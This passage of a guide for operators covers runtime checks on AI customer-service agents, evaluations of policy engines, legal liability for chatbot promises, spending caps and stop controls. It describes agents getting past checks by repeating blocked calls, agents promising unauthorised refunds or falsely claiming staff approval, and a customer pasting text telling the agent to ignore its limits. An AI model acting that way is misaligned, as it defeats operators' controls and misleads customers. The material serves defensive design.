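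Adding up refunds by order doesn't restrict refunds across different orders. A customer with four broken items on four orders may receive four refunds, and usually should. If the retailer wants to limit the total across all customers, it needs a separate hourly cap on spending. Commercial engines have begun to support rules about sequences of actions. AInauten's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, an item from a news aggregator, reports that AWS has added such rules to its product.

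### Translating a policy into rules

Most sentences in a customer-service policy are harder to turn into a runtime check than a dollar limit. Kang and colleagues sorted the requirements in three sample policies by what a check would need to know. None of the 28 requirements in the retail policy could be checked from the details of the tool call alone. For 27 of them, a check would need the conversation or an earlier database lookup, and the remaining one also fixed the order of two steps. In the telecom policy, 27 of the 50 requirements depended on order. For example, the agent must confirm that a bill is overdue, then request payment, then verify that the payment arrived.

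*NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns written limits into checks on named tools. A rule that a booking may have at most five passengers becomes a check on the booking tool. A rule that the agent must get the customer's explicit "yes" before changing a booking becomes a check on six tools, including those that cancel flights and send compensation certificates. An engineer translating that rule by hand could easily miss some of the six.

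The conditions on a refund often depend on data that the agent finds as it works. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must repay people who sent money in the past week. Nobody can list the permitted recipients and amounts in advance, so the rule requires the agent to list the transactions first and then allows only payments that match them. *LedgerAgent* (2026) applies the idea to shops. In one case, a customer who had paid with a gift card asked for the refund on her credit card. A general check passed the request because the credit card was a valid payment method on her account. A more specific rule checked the order's payment history and blocked the call, and the software returned the reason to the model. The agent explained the policy, and the customer accepted a refund to the gift card.

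If the retailer's engine blocks a refund without giving a reason, the model may try a smaller amount. The engine could instead return "This order has reached its refund limit. Send the claim to the approval queue and tell the customer that an employee will reply."

Translating a written limit into a rule can introduce small errors. AWS's refund example says that refunds must be "limited to $500 or less", but its rule permits only amounts below 500, so the engine would refuse a refund of exactly $500 that the written policy allows. AWS also offers to generate rules from plain English, and warns users to write unambiguously and verify the result. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which likewise uses a model to turn policies into checks, found a subtler error. An instruction to enable roaming for a customer who is abroad became a step that counted as satisfied if she was not travelling, even though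 the agent had never asked whether she was.

Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the policy has at least one rule and that every rule traces back to a requirement. Even then, some requirements cannot be turned into exact rules. *Sapien* gives the example of whether an email faithfully summarises a document. An operator can leave such requirements to the prompt, a filter or a person, but it should know which ones its rules don't cover.

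### What tests of customer-service agents found in 2026

Researchers usually test these checks on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. It succeeded τ-bench (2024). A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written policy. A task counts as solved if the database ends in the right state and the agent has given the customer the required information. Some tasks require the agent to refuse. Three systems from 2026 implement these checks in different ways.

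Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuide converts the policy into a map of steps. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model identifies the conversation's current step and reports what is still missing to the agent. If the agent proposes a change that the map does not yet allow, the software removes the proposed change and gives the reason.

The gate in *Think Before You Act* runs only before the agent changes a record or, in the telecom tasks, transfers the customer to a person. Ordinary code first compares the proposed call with the database records. A small model then answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the details. The model outputs probabilities instead of text, and the gate treats an answer as "no" only when the probability of "yes" is 5% or less.

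FORGE, by Palumbo and colleagues, is a policy engine in the strict sense. It records every message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that could have influenced each one. Before each action, it applies fixed rules to this record.

| System | Result without and with the check | Added cost | Can the agent get past it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuide | Tasks solved in all four runs: airline 46% and 62%, retail 60% and 61%, telecom 19% and 61% | $0.34 to $0.56 per task; more than five times the running time | Yes, by repeating a blocked call at once |
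| *Think Before You Act* | Telecom tasks solved in all three runs: up for all eight models, by 16.9 points on average; airline mixed | At most $0.0017 per task for the small model | Yes, after two rejected proposals |
| FORGE | Tasks solved per run: airline 74.7% and 81.5%, retail 86.3% and 87.4% | Under 7% more time and under 4% more money | Only by a route it does not intercept |

The rows are not a ranking, because the figures come from different models and simulated customers. The last column shows the differences between the designs more clearly than the scores do. After PolicyGuide blocks one action, it stops blocking until the customer writes again, and if its second model fails, the agent continues without it. The gate in *Think Before You Act* lets the next proposal through once the agent has used its two revisions. Both designs help a cooperative agent correct itself, but neither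 would enforce a $150 limit. A retailer that used PolicyGuide for guidance would still need a separate rule in front of the payment system.

In retail, PolicyGuide's gain was not statistically significant, and FORGE's was about one percentage point. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the policy, since the retail rules are mostly conditions that the agent can satisfy in any order, while the telecom rules form long sequences. A shop should therefore not expect a check to make its agent much better at its job. The reason to install one is to cap the loss from a mistake, which the scores do not measure.

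FORGE's results also suggest that blocking can help agents complete their work. In the 33 combinations of airline task and model where the engine blocked something at least once, the success rate was 31 points higher than without the engine. The agents generally used the refusal to find a permitted way forward. However, one of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse on airline tasks overall with the engine.

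*Think Before You Act* reports how much each part of its gate helped. In a single trial on airline tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 50% without the gate, 68% with only the code checks, 57% with only the small model's questions, and 72% with both, so most of the gain came from the code checks. When the researchers sent every change back once without checking it, GPT-4.1 did not improve, but gpt-oss-120b improved as much as it did with the full gate. For some agents, then, a second attempt may help as much as the check.

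Cost and speed could decide which check a shop uses. At $0.34 per retail task, PolicyGuide would cost the retailer $13,600 a month for 40,000 conversations. It also lengthened the average simulated conversation from 35 seconds to 194. At its per-task rate for airline tasks, the small model in *Think Before You Act* would cost about $68 for the same number of conversations, not counting the agent's extra attempts. FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond.

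The telecom gains may depend on which model plays the customer. The gain in *Think Before You Act* disappeared when another model replaced GPT-4.1 as the simulated customer. PolicyGuide's large telecom gain also came from tests with GPT-4.1 as the customer, and nobody has shown that it would hold with a different model. Palumbo and colleagues left telecom out because the best agents already solve over 98% of those tasks.

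### How many customers a filter stops by mistake

A check that relies on a model's judgement misses some violations and stops some people who have done nothing wrong. When violations are rare, even a good check wrongly stops many more people than its accuracy would suggest.

Suppose 200 of the retailer's 40,000 monthly conversations contain a forbidden request, such as a demand that the agent pay $400 without approval. The filter catches 95% of these and wrongly stops 2% of the rest.

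| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden request | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Legitimate conversation | 796 | 39,004 | 39,800 |
| Total | 986 | 39,014 | 40,000 |

The check stops 986 conversations, 190 of them correctly, or about 19%. The other 796 are with customers who have ordinary problems. These may well include a large share of the people with genuine claims above $150, whose messages most resemble the forbidden ones.

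Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than raising the detection rate. If the filter wrongly stopped 0.2% of legitimate conversations, it would wrongly block about 80 customers, and 70% of its blocks would be right. If it instead caught all 200 forbidden requests but kept the 2% false-alarm rate, only 20% of its blocks would be right. A vendor that advertises "95% detection" has left out the false-alarm rate, which is more important.

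The retailer can also have the filter pass suspicious conversations to an employee instead of blocking them. The 796 customers would then lose some time but still get an answer. Reviewing the 986 conversations at three minutes each would take about 49 hours a month. Since a policy engine already limits the payment, the retailer may reasonably use the filter only to choose which conversations staff read first.

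Errors of this size occur in practice. *Think Before You Act* reports that, in offline tests, its check on handovers to staff would have flagged 26% of the handovers in airline conversations that the agent had otherwise handled correctly. The check was switched off for the airline.

### Testing the check

Testing should start with the rule alone, without the model. An engineer sends proposed refunds to the payment tool and compares each outcome with the written policy. Fixed code gives the same answer each time, so one attempt per case is enough, except for simultaneous refunds, where the outcome depends on timing. Tests of the retailer's limit would include these cases.

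| Proposed action | Correct result |
|---|---|
| $149.99 on a new order | Pays |
| $150.00 on a new order | Pays |
| $150.01 on a new order | Waits for an employee |
| $60 on an order with $100 already refunded | Waits for an employee |
| $150 four times on one order, in four conversations | Pays once, then waits |
| $150 twice on one order at the same moment | Pays once, then waits |
| $400 after an employee approved $300 | Waits for a new approval |
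| $20 in store credit on an order with $140 refunded | Waits, if store credit counts |
| $50 while the policy engine is off | Blocks |

The most important cases to test are those at and next to the limit. AWS publishes a test script for a refund rule that includes a $750 request, which the engine should refuse. That test is useful, but it would pass whether the rule allowed refunds "below 500" or "500 or less".

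The case with the $300 approval tests whether an approval belongs to a particular action. If it didn't, an agent could obtain permission for a small refund and use it for a large one. FORGE enforces a similar limit in a system where agents look up drug records. Approval there covers only the agent session that obtained it, and a new session needs its own.

The next step is to test the whole agent, with the model in place and people or another model playing customers. The same case can turn out differently each time, so it needs many runs. Kang and colleagues' unassisted agent solved 80% of retail tasks in an average run, but only 60% in all four runs. Estimating rare failures takes even more runs. If a forbidden payment never appears in 60 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 5% at 95% confidence, and 300 clean runs lower that limit to about 1%. The tester should count how often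 the model proposes a forbidden refund as well as how often one goes through. A rising number of proposals means that the prompt has stopped working, even if the engine still blocks every one.

An action that follows the policy can still be wrong for the customer. In *Think Before You Act*, 42 of 101 incorrect calls failed none of the questions compiled from the policy, because those questions covered the rules but not the customer's request. An agent that refunds $85 for the wrong lamp passes every test in the table above. Testers also have to compare the outcome with the customer's request.

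Kaptein and colleagues recommend that operators run a new rule for a while in a mode that only records what it would have done, and compare the results with a representative sample of past conversations, before letting it block anyone. The retailer could run its filter this way for a month and find the 796 mistaken stops before they affected any customer.

Once the check is live, a person should read the log of blocked actions, weekly at first, and mark each block as right or wrong. The log should record the proposed action, the facts the rule used, the rule's version and the explanation given to the model. If most of the wrong blocks come from one rule, that rule probably misstates the policy. Several blocked refunds in a row on one order may mean that a customer is testing the limit or that the agent has misunderstood the refusal.

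The log of blocks does not include the violations that the check missed. Random sampling will not help much either, because only ten of the 39,014 conversations that the filter let through were forbidden, and a sample of 500 would contain about 0.13 of them on average. The retailer does better to plant known violations among its test conversations and count how many get through. It should repeat these tests whenever someone changes the model, the prompt, a tool or a rule, and the 30 days' notice in its vendor contract gives it time to do so.

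## Limiting what the agent can promise or agree to

A check on the refund tool does not stop the agent from promising a customer $400 for a broken table. Whether the retailer has to honour the promise depends largely on what the customer could reasonably believe when she read it. Most of the relevant rules come from agency law, which courts developed for human representatives.

### Authority when the representative is a person

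The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard account of American agency law, summarizes court-made rules. No legislature enacted it, but judges often follow it. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority to do something when she reasonably believes, from what her principal (the person she acts for) has conveyed to her, that the principal wants her to do it. Suppose the retailer also employs Dana to answer the telephone and has told her never to refund more than $150. Because she knows the cap, she has no actual authority to promise a $400 refund.

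Dana may still have apparent authority, which depends on the retailer's own conduct. The retailer gave her its telephone line and the job of settling complaints. A caller with a broken $400 table has no reason to suspect a cap, so Dana's promise binds the retailer, which can discipline her but still has to pay. According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), a teaching note, actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief and apparent authority on the outsider's. A private instruction to Dana changes only her own belief, so the cap is only an internal limit.

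Apparent authority also has limits. Dana cannot create it by overstating her powers, because the caller's belief must trace back to the retailer. It also would not cover a $4,000 refund on a $400 table, which no caller could reasonably expect. But it can outlast actual authority. If Dana could approve $500 refunds until last week, a regular customer who received one in the spring may go on relying on her until he has reason to know that her limit has changed.

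If a representative deals with customers without revealing which business she represents, that business still may not rely on instructions that cut her authority below what an outsider would reasonably assume. An operator that runs its assistant under another company's brand should therefore not expect its private limits on the assistant to protect it.

A business can also ratify a promise afterwards. DeMott, who was the Restatement's reporter (its principal drafter), explains in *Ratification* that the agent's authority then dates from the original act. If Dana promised the money by 1 June and her manager approved on 10 June, the retailer would already be late. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, the business must have consciously decided to approve, with full knowledge of the relevant events. A manager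 who reads the complaint and writes "we'll honour this" has ratified the promise.

### Why software does not fit, and why the operator is still liable

The Restatement requires an agent to consent to act for the principal, and a language model cannot consent because it is not a legal person. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The Restatement does extend apparent authority to "an agent or other actor", so a customer's lawyer could argue that the phrase covers software, but the drafters almost certainly meant people. A test of whether the agent reasonably believed that it could offer $400 makes even less sense for software.

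In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that applying agency law directly to software is a mistake. They use it instead as a list of problems for designers to solve, such as how to set an agent's authority and what outsiders know about it. This reading is useful because the retailer can learn from Dana's case which fact it has to control, even if a court never calls the chatbot an agent.

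The misfit rarely helps the operator, because courts have other ways to hold it responsible. The simplest is to treat the software as a tool. The promise is then the retailer's own statement, like a printed price label, and there is no separate person who could have exceeded their authority. The cap therefore protects the retailer even less than it did in Dana's case. The customer still has to show that a reasonable reader would take the words as a commitment.

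Another basis for liability is estoppel, a rule that stops a party from denying what it led someone else to believe. A business that carelessly causes an outsider to believe that someone is acting for it can be liable if the outsider justifiably changes her position as a result. A customer who threw away the broken table and bought another because the chat promised her money could make this argument. She could also claim negligent misrepresentation, which concerns careless and misleading statements and does not require an agency relationship. A Canadian passenger won against Air Canada on that ground.

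### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The facts come from the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept such requests after travel.

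Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for $845.38 (all sums are in Canadian dollars). An employee had said by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that they discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and corresponded with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chat. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, and pointed to the linked page. Moffatt did not accept the airline's offer of a $200 coupon.

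Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and took it to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The much-quoted "separate legal entity" argument is his reading of the airline's position. He answered that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

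He then found that the elements of negligent misrepresentation were met. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer, its statement was misleading, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money by doing so. The link was no defence, because the airline could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also cited its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but that defence failed because the airline did not submit the relevant part.

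Moffatt had claimed $880. Rivers calculated that the two flights would have cost $979.48 at $380 each plus taxes and charges. He subtracted this from the $1,630.36 he said Moffatt had paid, which left damages of $650.88. The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $1,640.36, however. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, the airline had to pay $812.02.

Companies and lawyers cite the case far more often than its rank justifies. The tribunal hears small claims in British Columbia, and Rivers decided this one on written submissions, between a passenger without a lawyer and an airline represented by an employee. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision, and it binds no American or European court. In a message to fellow law academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather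 superficially. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the ruling does not establish that the chatbot ran on a language model.

Rivers also did not decide whether the chatbot's answer was a binding promise. Negligent misrepresentation compensates people who relied on a false statement and suffered a loss as a result. A customer who was promised $400 and did nothing in response has no such loss, and would have to argue contract or apparent authority. The retailer could defend against a negligence claim with records of tests, blocked replies and corrections, which Air Canada never produced, but those records would not be a defence to a claim that it had agreed to pay.

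### The Hangzhou chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

A Chinese court reached the opposite result in a case about a chat application's promise to pay compensation. A user surnamed Liang asked the general-purpose application about university admissions, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated the claim. According to City News Service, it then wrote, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan," and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the company, which ran the application on its own model, for 9,999 yuan.

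The court has not published the full judgment. The most detailed account is CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons that draws on the court's announcement. It dates the ruling to December 2025. Gowling WLG, another law firm, gives January 2026, but the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had taken effect, so the earlier date must be right. Neither side appealed.

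The court gave three reasons why the promise did not bind the company. First, an AI system has no legal status in China and so cannot make a binding declaration. Second, the promise was not the company's declaration either, because the application was not its agent, representative or messenger, and nothing showed that the company had used it to convey an intention to pay compensation. Sixth Tone reports this as a finding that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf. Third, Liang could not reasonably rely on the promise, because such output is known to be uncertain.

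Liang's claim over the false information also failed. The court required proof of fault and found none, because the company had placed conspicuous warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and had taken the usual technical measures to improve accuracy. The court also stressed that he had suffered no actual harm.

The first of the three reasons is consistent with *Moffatt*, where Rivers also refused to treat the software as a separate person. The cases differ on whether the software's statements were the company's own. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its fares, and the false answer was about those fares. The Hangzhou application answered questions about anything, and nobody had set it up to settle claims for compensation. Liang had also seen repeated warnings, and he had lost nothing.

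The retailer is in Air Canada's position. It programmed its agent to discuss refunds with customers and to issue some, so even under the Hangzhou reasoning a customer could argue that the retailer used the software to convey its decisions. The retailer might use the court's third reason and argue that everyone knows chatbots make things up, but that would be hard to reconcile with inviting customers to settle complaints in the chat. The argument would work better against a promise far outside the agent's job, such as $10,000 for distress over a late lamp.

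### Contracts formed by machines

Legislatures dealt with contracts made by software well before language models. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did (section 14, reproduced in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*). An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract, for instance when the person freely does something she knows will complete the deal. Other law determines the contract's terms. According to the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act.

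The drafters' official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool, and generally make whoever uses a tool responsible for its results. The intention that contract law requires comes from programming the machine and putting it to use. The retailer therefore gains nothing by arguing that no employee meant to offer $400. The drafters foresaw software that could learn and act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent to account for it.

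Section 10 lets an individual undo an error she made while dealing with a company's electronic agent, such as ordering ten lamps instead of one, if the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must notify the company promptly, return the goods or follow its reasonable instructions, and not have used or benefited from the goods. The company cannot remove this right by contract. It has no similar protection when its own software makes the error, so it must rely on the general law of mistake. It will then usually need to show that the customer had reason to know something was wrong and that the company had not taken on the risk.

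The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting deals with unexpected output more directly. UNCITRAL, the UN body for international trade law, adopted it in July 2024 as a template for national legislation, so it has force only in countries that have enacted it. The text and official guide, UNCITRAL (2025), start from the principle that a business using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of the output. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act the output is. Without such an agreement, the output counts as the act of the person who used the system to produce it, even if the result was unexpected.

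Article 8 is an optional exception. The other party may not rely on the system's action if the business could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the business did not expect it. According to the guide, this covers programming errors, interference by third parties, and systems that work as designed but still produce a surprising result.

| The agent's promise | Could the retailer reasonably have expected it? | Should the customer have known it was unexpected? | Likely result under article 8 |
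|---|---|---|---|
| $400 for a broken $400 table | Yes, models are known to exceed their instructions | No | She may rely on it |
| $4,000 for the same table | Perhaps not | Yes | The retailer has a fair case for refusing |
| $400 after she pasted in text telling the agent to ignore its limits | Arguable, since such attacks are common | Yes | Uncertain |

The last row shows a weakness in the test. As an attack becomes more widely known, it gets harder for a business to argue that the result was unexpected, even against the attacker. A court would probably turn to fraud or mistake instead, which article 8 leaves available.

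Companies whose software deals with other companies' software can agree in advance on what counts as an "unexpected outcome". *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft for the European Law Institute, which has not adopted it, offers three definitions: an outcome outside the purposes or parameters in the contract, one the parties could not reasonably have expected, or one that departs from the parameters the system's user set.

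Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent orders stock from a lamp maker and has a private limit of $10,000 per order. If the agent orders $14,000 worth, the third definition may let the retailer call the order unexpected because it exceeded a limit the lamp maker never saw. The draft reduces this risk by requiring each party's settings to match the contract, but a supplier should still insist on the first definition, with the limit written into the agreement.

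### Three ways to deal with a $400 promise

If the agent ignores its instruction ten times a month, as estimated earlier, and promises more than $150 each time, the retailer has three practical remedies besides the instruction.

The first is the notice beside the chat window, which protects the retailer only if the customer sees it, in a language she reads, before the assistant makes the promise. A general warning that the assistant may make mistakes is weaker because it does not identify which statements to doubt. The Hangzhou court gave weight to such warnings, but in *Moffatt* a link to the correct rule was not enough.

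The notice should also cover false claims that staff have approved a refund, since these are the most plausible way around it. If the agent writes "A colleague has approved your $400," a customer who knows that staff approve large refunds would reasonably believe it. The retailer could add, "Our staff confirm every larger refund by email from refunds@, with a reference number." Staff then have to follow that procedure, because if they routinely pay whatever the agent promised in the chat, customers may reasonably stop believing the notice.

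The second is to block the wording. A runtime check holds each reply, looks for a commitment to pay, and compares the amount with the refunds that the payment system or an employee has approved. A search for any figure above $150 would wrongly stop "Your $400 table arrived on Tuesday" and miss "You'll get all your money back". A classifier handles both better but makes errors. If it caught nine of the ten promises and wrongly held 0.5% of the other conversations, it would hold about 200 harmless ones. That is tolerable if the agent simply rewrites the reply. The retailer could also have ordinary code write every sentence that announces a refund, using the amount the payment system returned.

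The third is a confirmation step. The agent may discuss a refund in the chat, but the retailer agrees to one only on a separate screen or in an email, with figures taken from its own records. In the table case, the screen might read "Approved now: $150. Sent to our staff for a decision: $250." In a sale, a checkout page that takes its price from the catalogue corrects an agent that has quoted half price. The comments on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recommend confirmation screens so that customers can catch their own errors, and the same screen can correct the agent's. But a customer who read "We will refund $400" can argue that the retailer had already agreed, unless the notice told her that only a confirmation counts.

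| Remedy | What it changes | What gets past it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice beside the chat | What the customer can reasonably believe | Customers who never saw it; a false claim that staff approved, if the notice does not cover it | Almost none |
| Block on the wording | Whether she receives the promise at all | Vague or unusual wording | A short delay on every reply, and some needless rewrites |
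| Confirmation step | When the retailer commits itself | Customers who act on the chat before confirmation | One more step for every customer |

I would start with the notice and the confirmation step, which support each other and do not depend on a model's judgement. I would add the block where a false promise could cause a loss before anyone confirms it, for example when a bereaved passenger buys a ticket the same evening. None of these remedies lets the retailer refuse money it owes under consumer law. The cap determines who may approve a refund on a broken table, but the customer may be entitled to one whatever the agent wrote.

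Some promises will still get through, and an employee should decide on each after reading the transcript. Paying the promised $400 for a broken $400 table is usually right, and costs less than arguing. Desai and Riedl cite a company whose chief executive honoured the wrong prices his software had quoted and kept testing it for further errors. Knowingly honouring a promise is likely to count as ratification, so the employee should name the order and the amount in her reply and avoid saying that the retailer stands by what its assistant says in general. If the agent promised $400 for an $85 lamp, she can refuse the excess and point to the notice, provided the retailer kept a record of the version the customer saw.

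## Limiting money and stopping the agent

An employee can deal with mistaken promises one at a time, but a faulty agent can pay out money faster than anyone reads the log. Suppose that after a software update the retailer's agent mistakes delivered orders for returned ones and refunds $150 on a different order every two seconds. The policy engine allows each refund because it is within the $150 limit for that order. After 45 minutes the retailer has lost $202,500 on 1,350 refunds.

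### Caps on single payments and caps over time

A per-action cap limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that is told to buy ten chairs at $100 each and instead buys one chair 1,000 times. The bill is $100,000 instead of $1,000, yet every purchase would pass a $150 cap.

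A cap over time limits the total the agent can pay in a period. If the retailer sets the cap at $5,000 an hour, the engine allows 33 of the faulty refunds, worth $4,950. About 66 seconds after the fault begins, the engine blocks the next refund because it would bring the total to $5,100.

If the total resets on the hour, a fault that begins just before eleven can use up one hour's allowance and then the next, paying out $9,900 in just over two minutes. Counting the previous 60 minutes instead prevents this, but each payment drops out of the total an hour later and the agent starts paying again. Over an eight-hour night it could still lose about $39,600. A better design switches off the agent's refunds when it reaches the cap and keeps them off until a named employee has looked at the recent payments and switched refunds back on.

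A dollar cap is slow to catch small errors. If the faulty refunds were $5 each, the agent would make 1,000 of them over 33 minutes before it reached the $5,000 cap, so the retailer should also cap the number of refunds. Someone could also use up the allowance on purpose with a burst of false claims, leaving genuine customers waiting. A lower cap for each customer makes that harder.

The approval threshold does not catch this fault, because every faulty refund is exactly $150 and no employee sees them. The retailer could lower the threshold to $50, which would slow the fault greatly, since one employee could properly review only 11 refunds in 45 minutes. But if the agent pays 6,000 refunds a month and half exceed $50, reviewing those at four minutes each would take 200 hours a month.

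### Setting the hourly cap

The retailer should start with its hourly refund totals for the past year, because a monthly average hides the peaks. Suppose it issues 25 refunds averaging $60, or $1,500, in the busiest hour of an ordinary day. On the first working day after Christmas, it issues 100 an hour, or $6,000, for four hours. The table compares three caps, assuming that staff handle refunds beyond the cap by hand and let the agent resume each hour.

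| Hourly cap | Loss from the $150 fault before the cap stops it | Customers who wait on the busy day | Staff time for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,950, after 26 seconds | 268 | About 18 hours |
| $5,000 | $4,950, after 66 seconds | 68 | About 4.5 hours |
| $10,000 | $9,900, after 132 seconds | None | None |

The loss is smaller if the agent has already paid genuine refunds that hour, because those also count toward the cap. A cap of $5,000 is sensible here. It is more than three times the ordinary peak, so it should rarely block a genuine refund, and the retailer can raise it to $10,000 for the one day when it would.

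A temporary increase needs an end date. On its *Market Access Rule* page, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, lists failings it has found at firms. These include changing limits during the day without adequate procedures for approving the change or restoring the old limit, and being unable to show why a limit was reasonable. The retailer can avoid both problems by keeping the hourly figures behind its cap and having the software restore the $5,000 cap at midnight.

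### Budgets for computing costs

An agent can also waste money without making a payment. Mayer Brown warns that an agent stuck in a loop could run up large computing bills within hours. The cost grows faster than the number of steps, because the model reads the whole text again at each one. If each step adds k tokens (the fragments of words by which providers charge), then n steps require the model to read about

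k × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. With 1,000 tokens added per step, a ten-step conversation reads 55,000. A loop of 500 steps reads about 125 million, which at an assumed price of $2 per million costs $250, against 11 cents for the normal conversation. Providers often charge less for text the model has just read, so the real bill may be lower, but a few hundred looping conversations would still be expensive.

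The retailer can limit the number of steps in each conversation and the total spending per day. These budgets don't measure the money the agent moves, since the 500-step loop might issue no refunds and a $150 refund might take three steps. They can also stop the agent partway through a task, such as after it has cancelled an order but before it has refunded the customer. When a conversation runs out of budget, the software should pass it to an employee with a list of the actions the agent has already taken.

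### Where the law already requires limits

Stock trading rules are the clearest example of law that requires runtime limits on money. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5, issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires their controls to be reasonably designed to reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold. The thresholds apply to the total for each customer and for the firm, so a series of small orders can exceed them just as one large order can. The controls must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that appear to be duplicates.

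The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it can't rely on a customer's promise to trade within a limit. It must also review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify it. The rule sets no dollar figure. According to a Mondaq note on SEC staff answers from 2014, choosing a threshold takes "reasonable business judgment".

The EU's counterpart, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), binds investment firms that trade by algorithm and is more specific about how the controls must work. Before an order leaves the firm, software must check its price, value and volume, and limit the number of messages the firm sends. Orders count towards the limits as soon as they are sent, even if they are unfilled. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until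 a designated employee turns it back on. A firm may override a block only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, and only after its risk managers verify the request and a designated person authorises it.

Both sets of rules apply regardless of what kind of software generates the order, so a firm that let an AI agent trade through its systems would need the same controls. The rules do not apply to the retailer, but it can copy their design. If a vendor runs the retailer's agent, the equivalent of "direct and exclusive control" is a cap that the retailer sets and the vendor cannot raise.

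### Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened at a broker that lacked such controls. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a router that split each incoming order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In July 2012 it installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had relied on a counter to stop sending orders when the original order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in the code without retesting the function. The new code reused the setting that had switched the old function on.

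On 1 August 2012 the server therefore kept sending orders for trades that were already complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders in about 45 minutes, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost over $460 million and paid a $12 million penalty. According to the SEC (2013), the case was its first enforcement action under the rule.

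The Knight account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million cap, but no software connected the cap to the router, so orders continued after the account had passed it. Knight had no firm-wide threshold that would have blocked new orders automatically. Staff watched a screen that showed positions but not limits, raised no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The router also had no check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. For the retailer, that check would compare refunds with the returns its warehouse has recorded, and it would catch the fault at the first refund.

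The SEC found that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the event. A cap would also have been useful, because it works before anyone understands the fault. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old function before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff did not act on them.

### Stopping the agent

A stop control lets a person halt the agent when no cap has done so. Knight had no procedure for this. Its engineers looked for the problem while the router kept trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run the old function too and increased the flow of orders.

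The EU regulation requires firms to have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Firms must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that they can stop one without stopping the rest. Alerts must reach staff within five seconds of the event, and firms must test their shutdown arrangements every year.

The retailer's stop control belongs in the policy engine, like the refund limit, and should also cancel pending refunds. Each copy of the agent should have its own login, because if several share one, the retailer cannot tell which copy is at fault and has to stop them all.

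The sample vendor clause on suspension allows 15 minutes to stop all actions. In that time the faulty agent could pay another 450 refunds, worth $67,500, so the retailer needs its own off switch for the payment account and someone on duty at all hours to use it. Even a prompt stop leaves customers with half-finished requests and does not recover money already paid out.

### No general duty to set a cap

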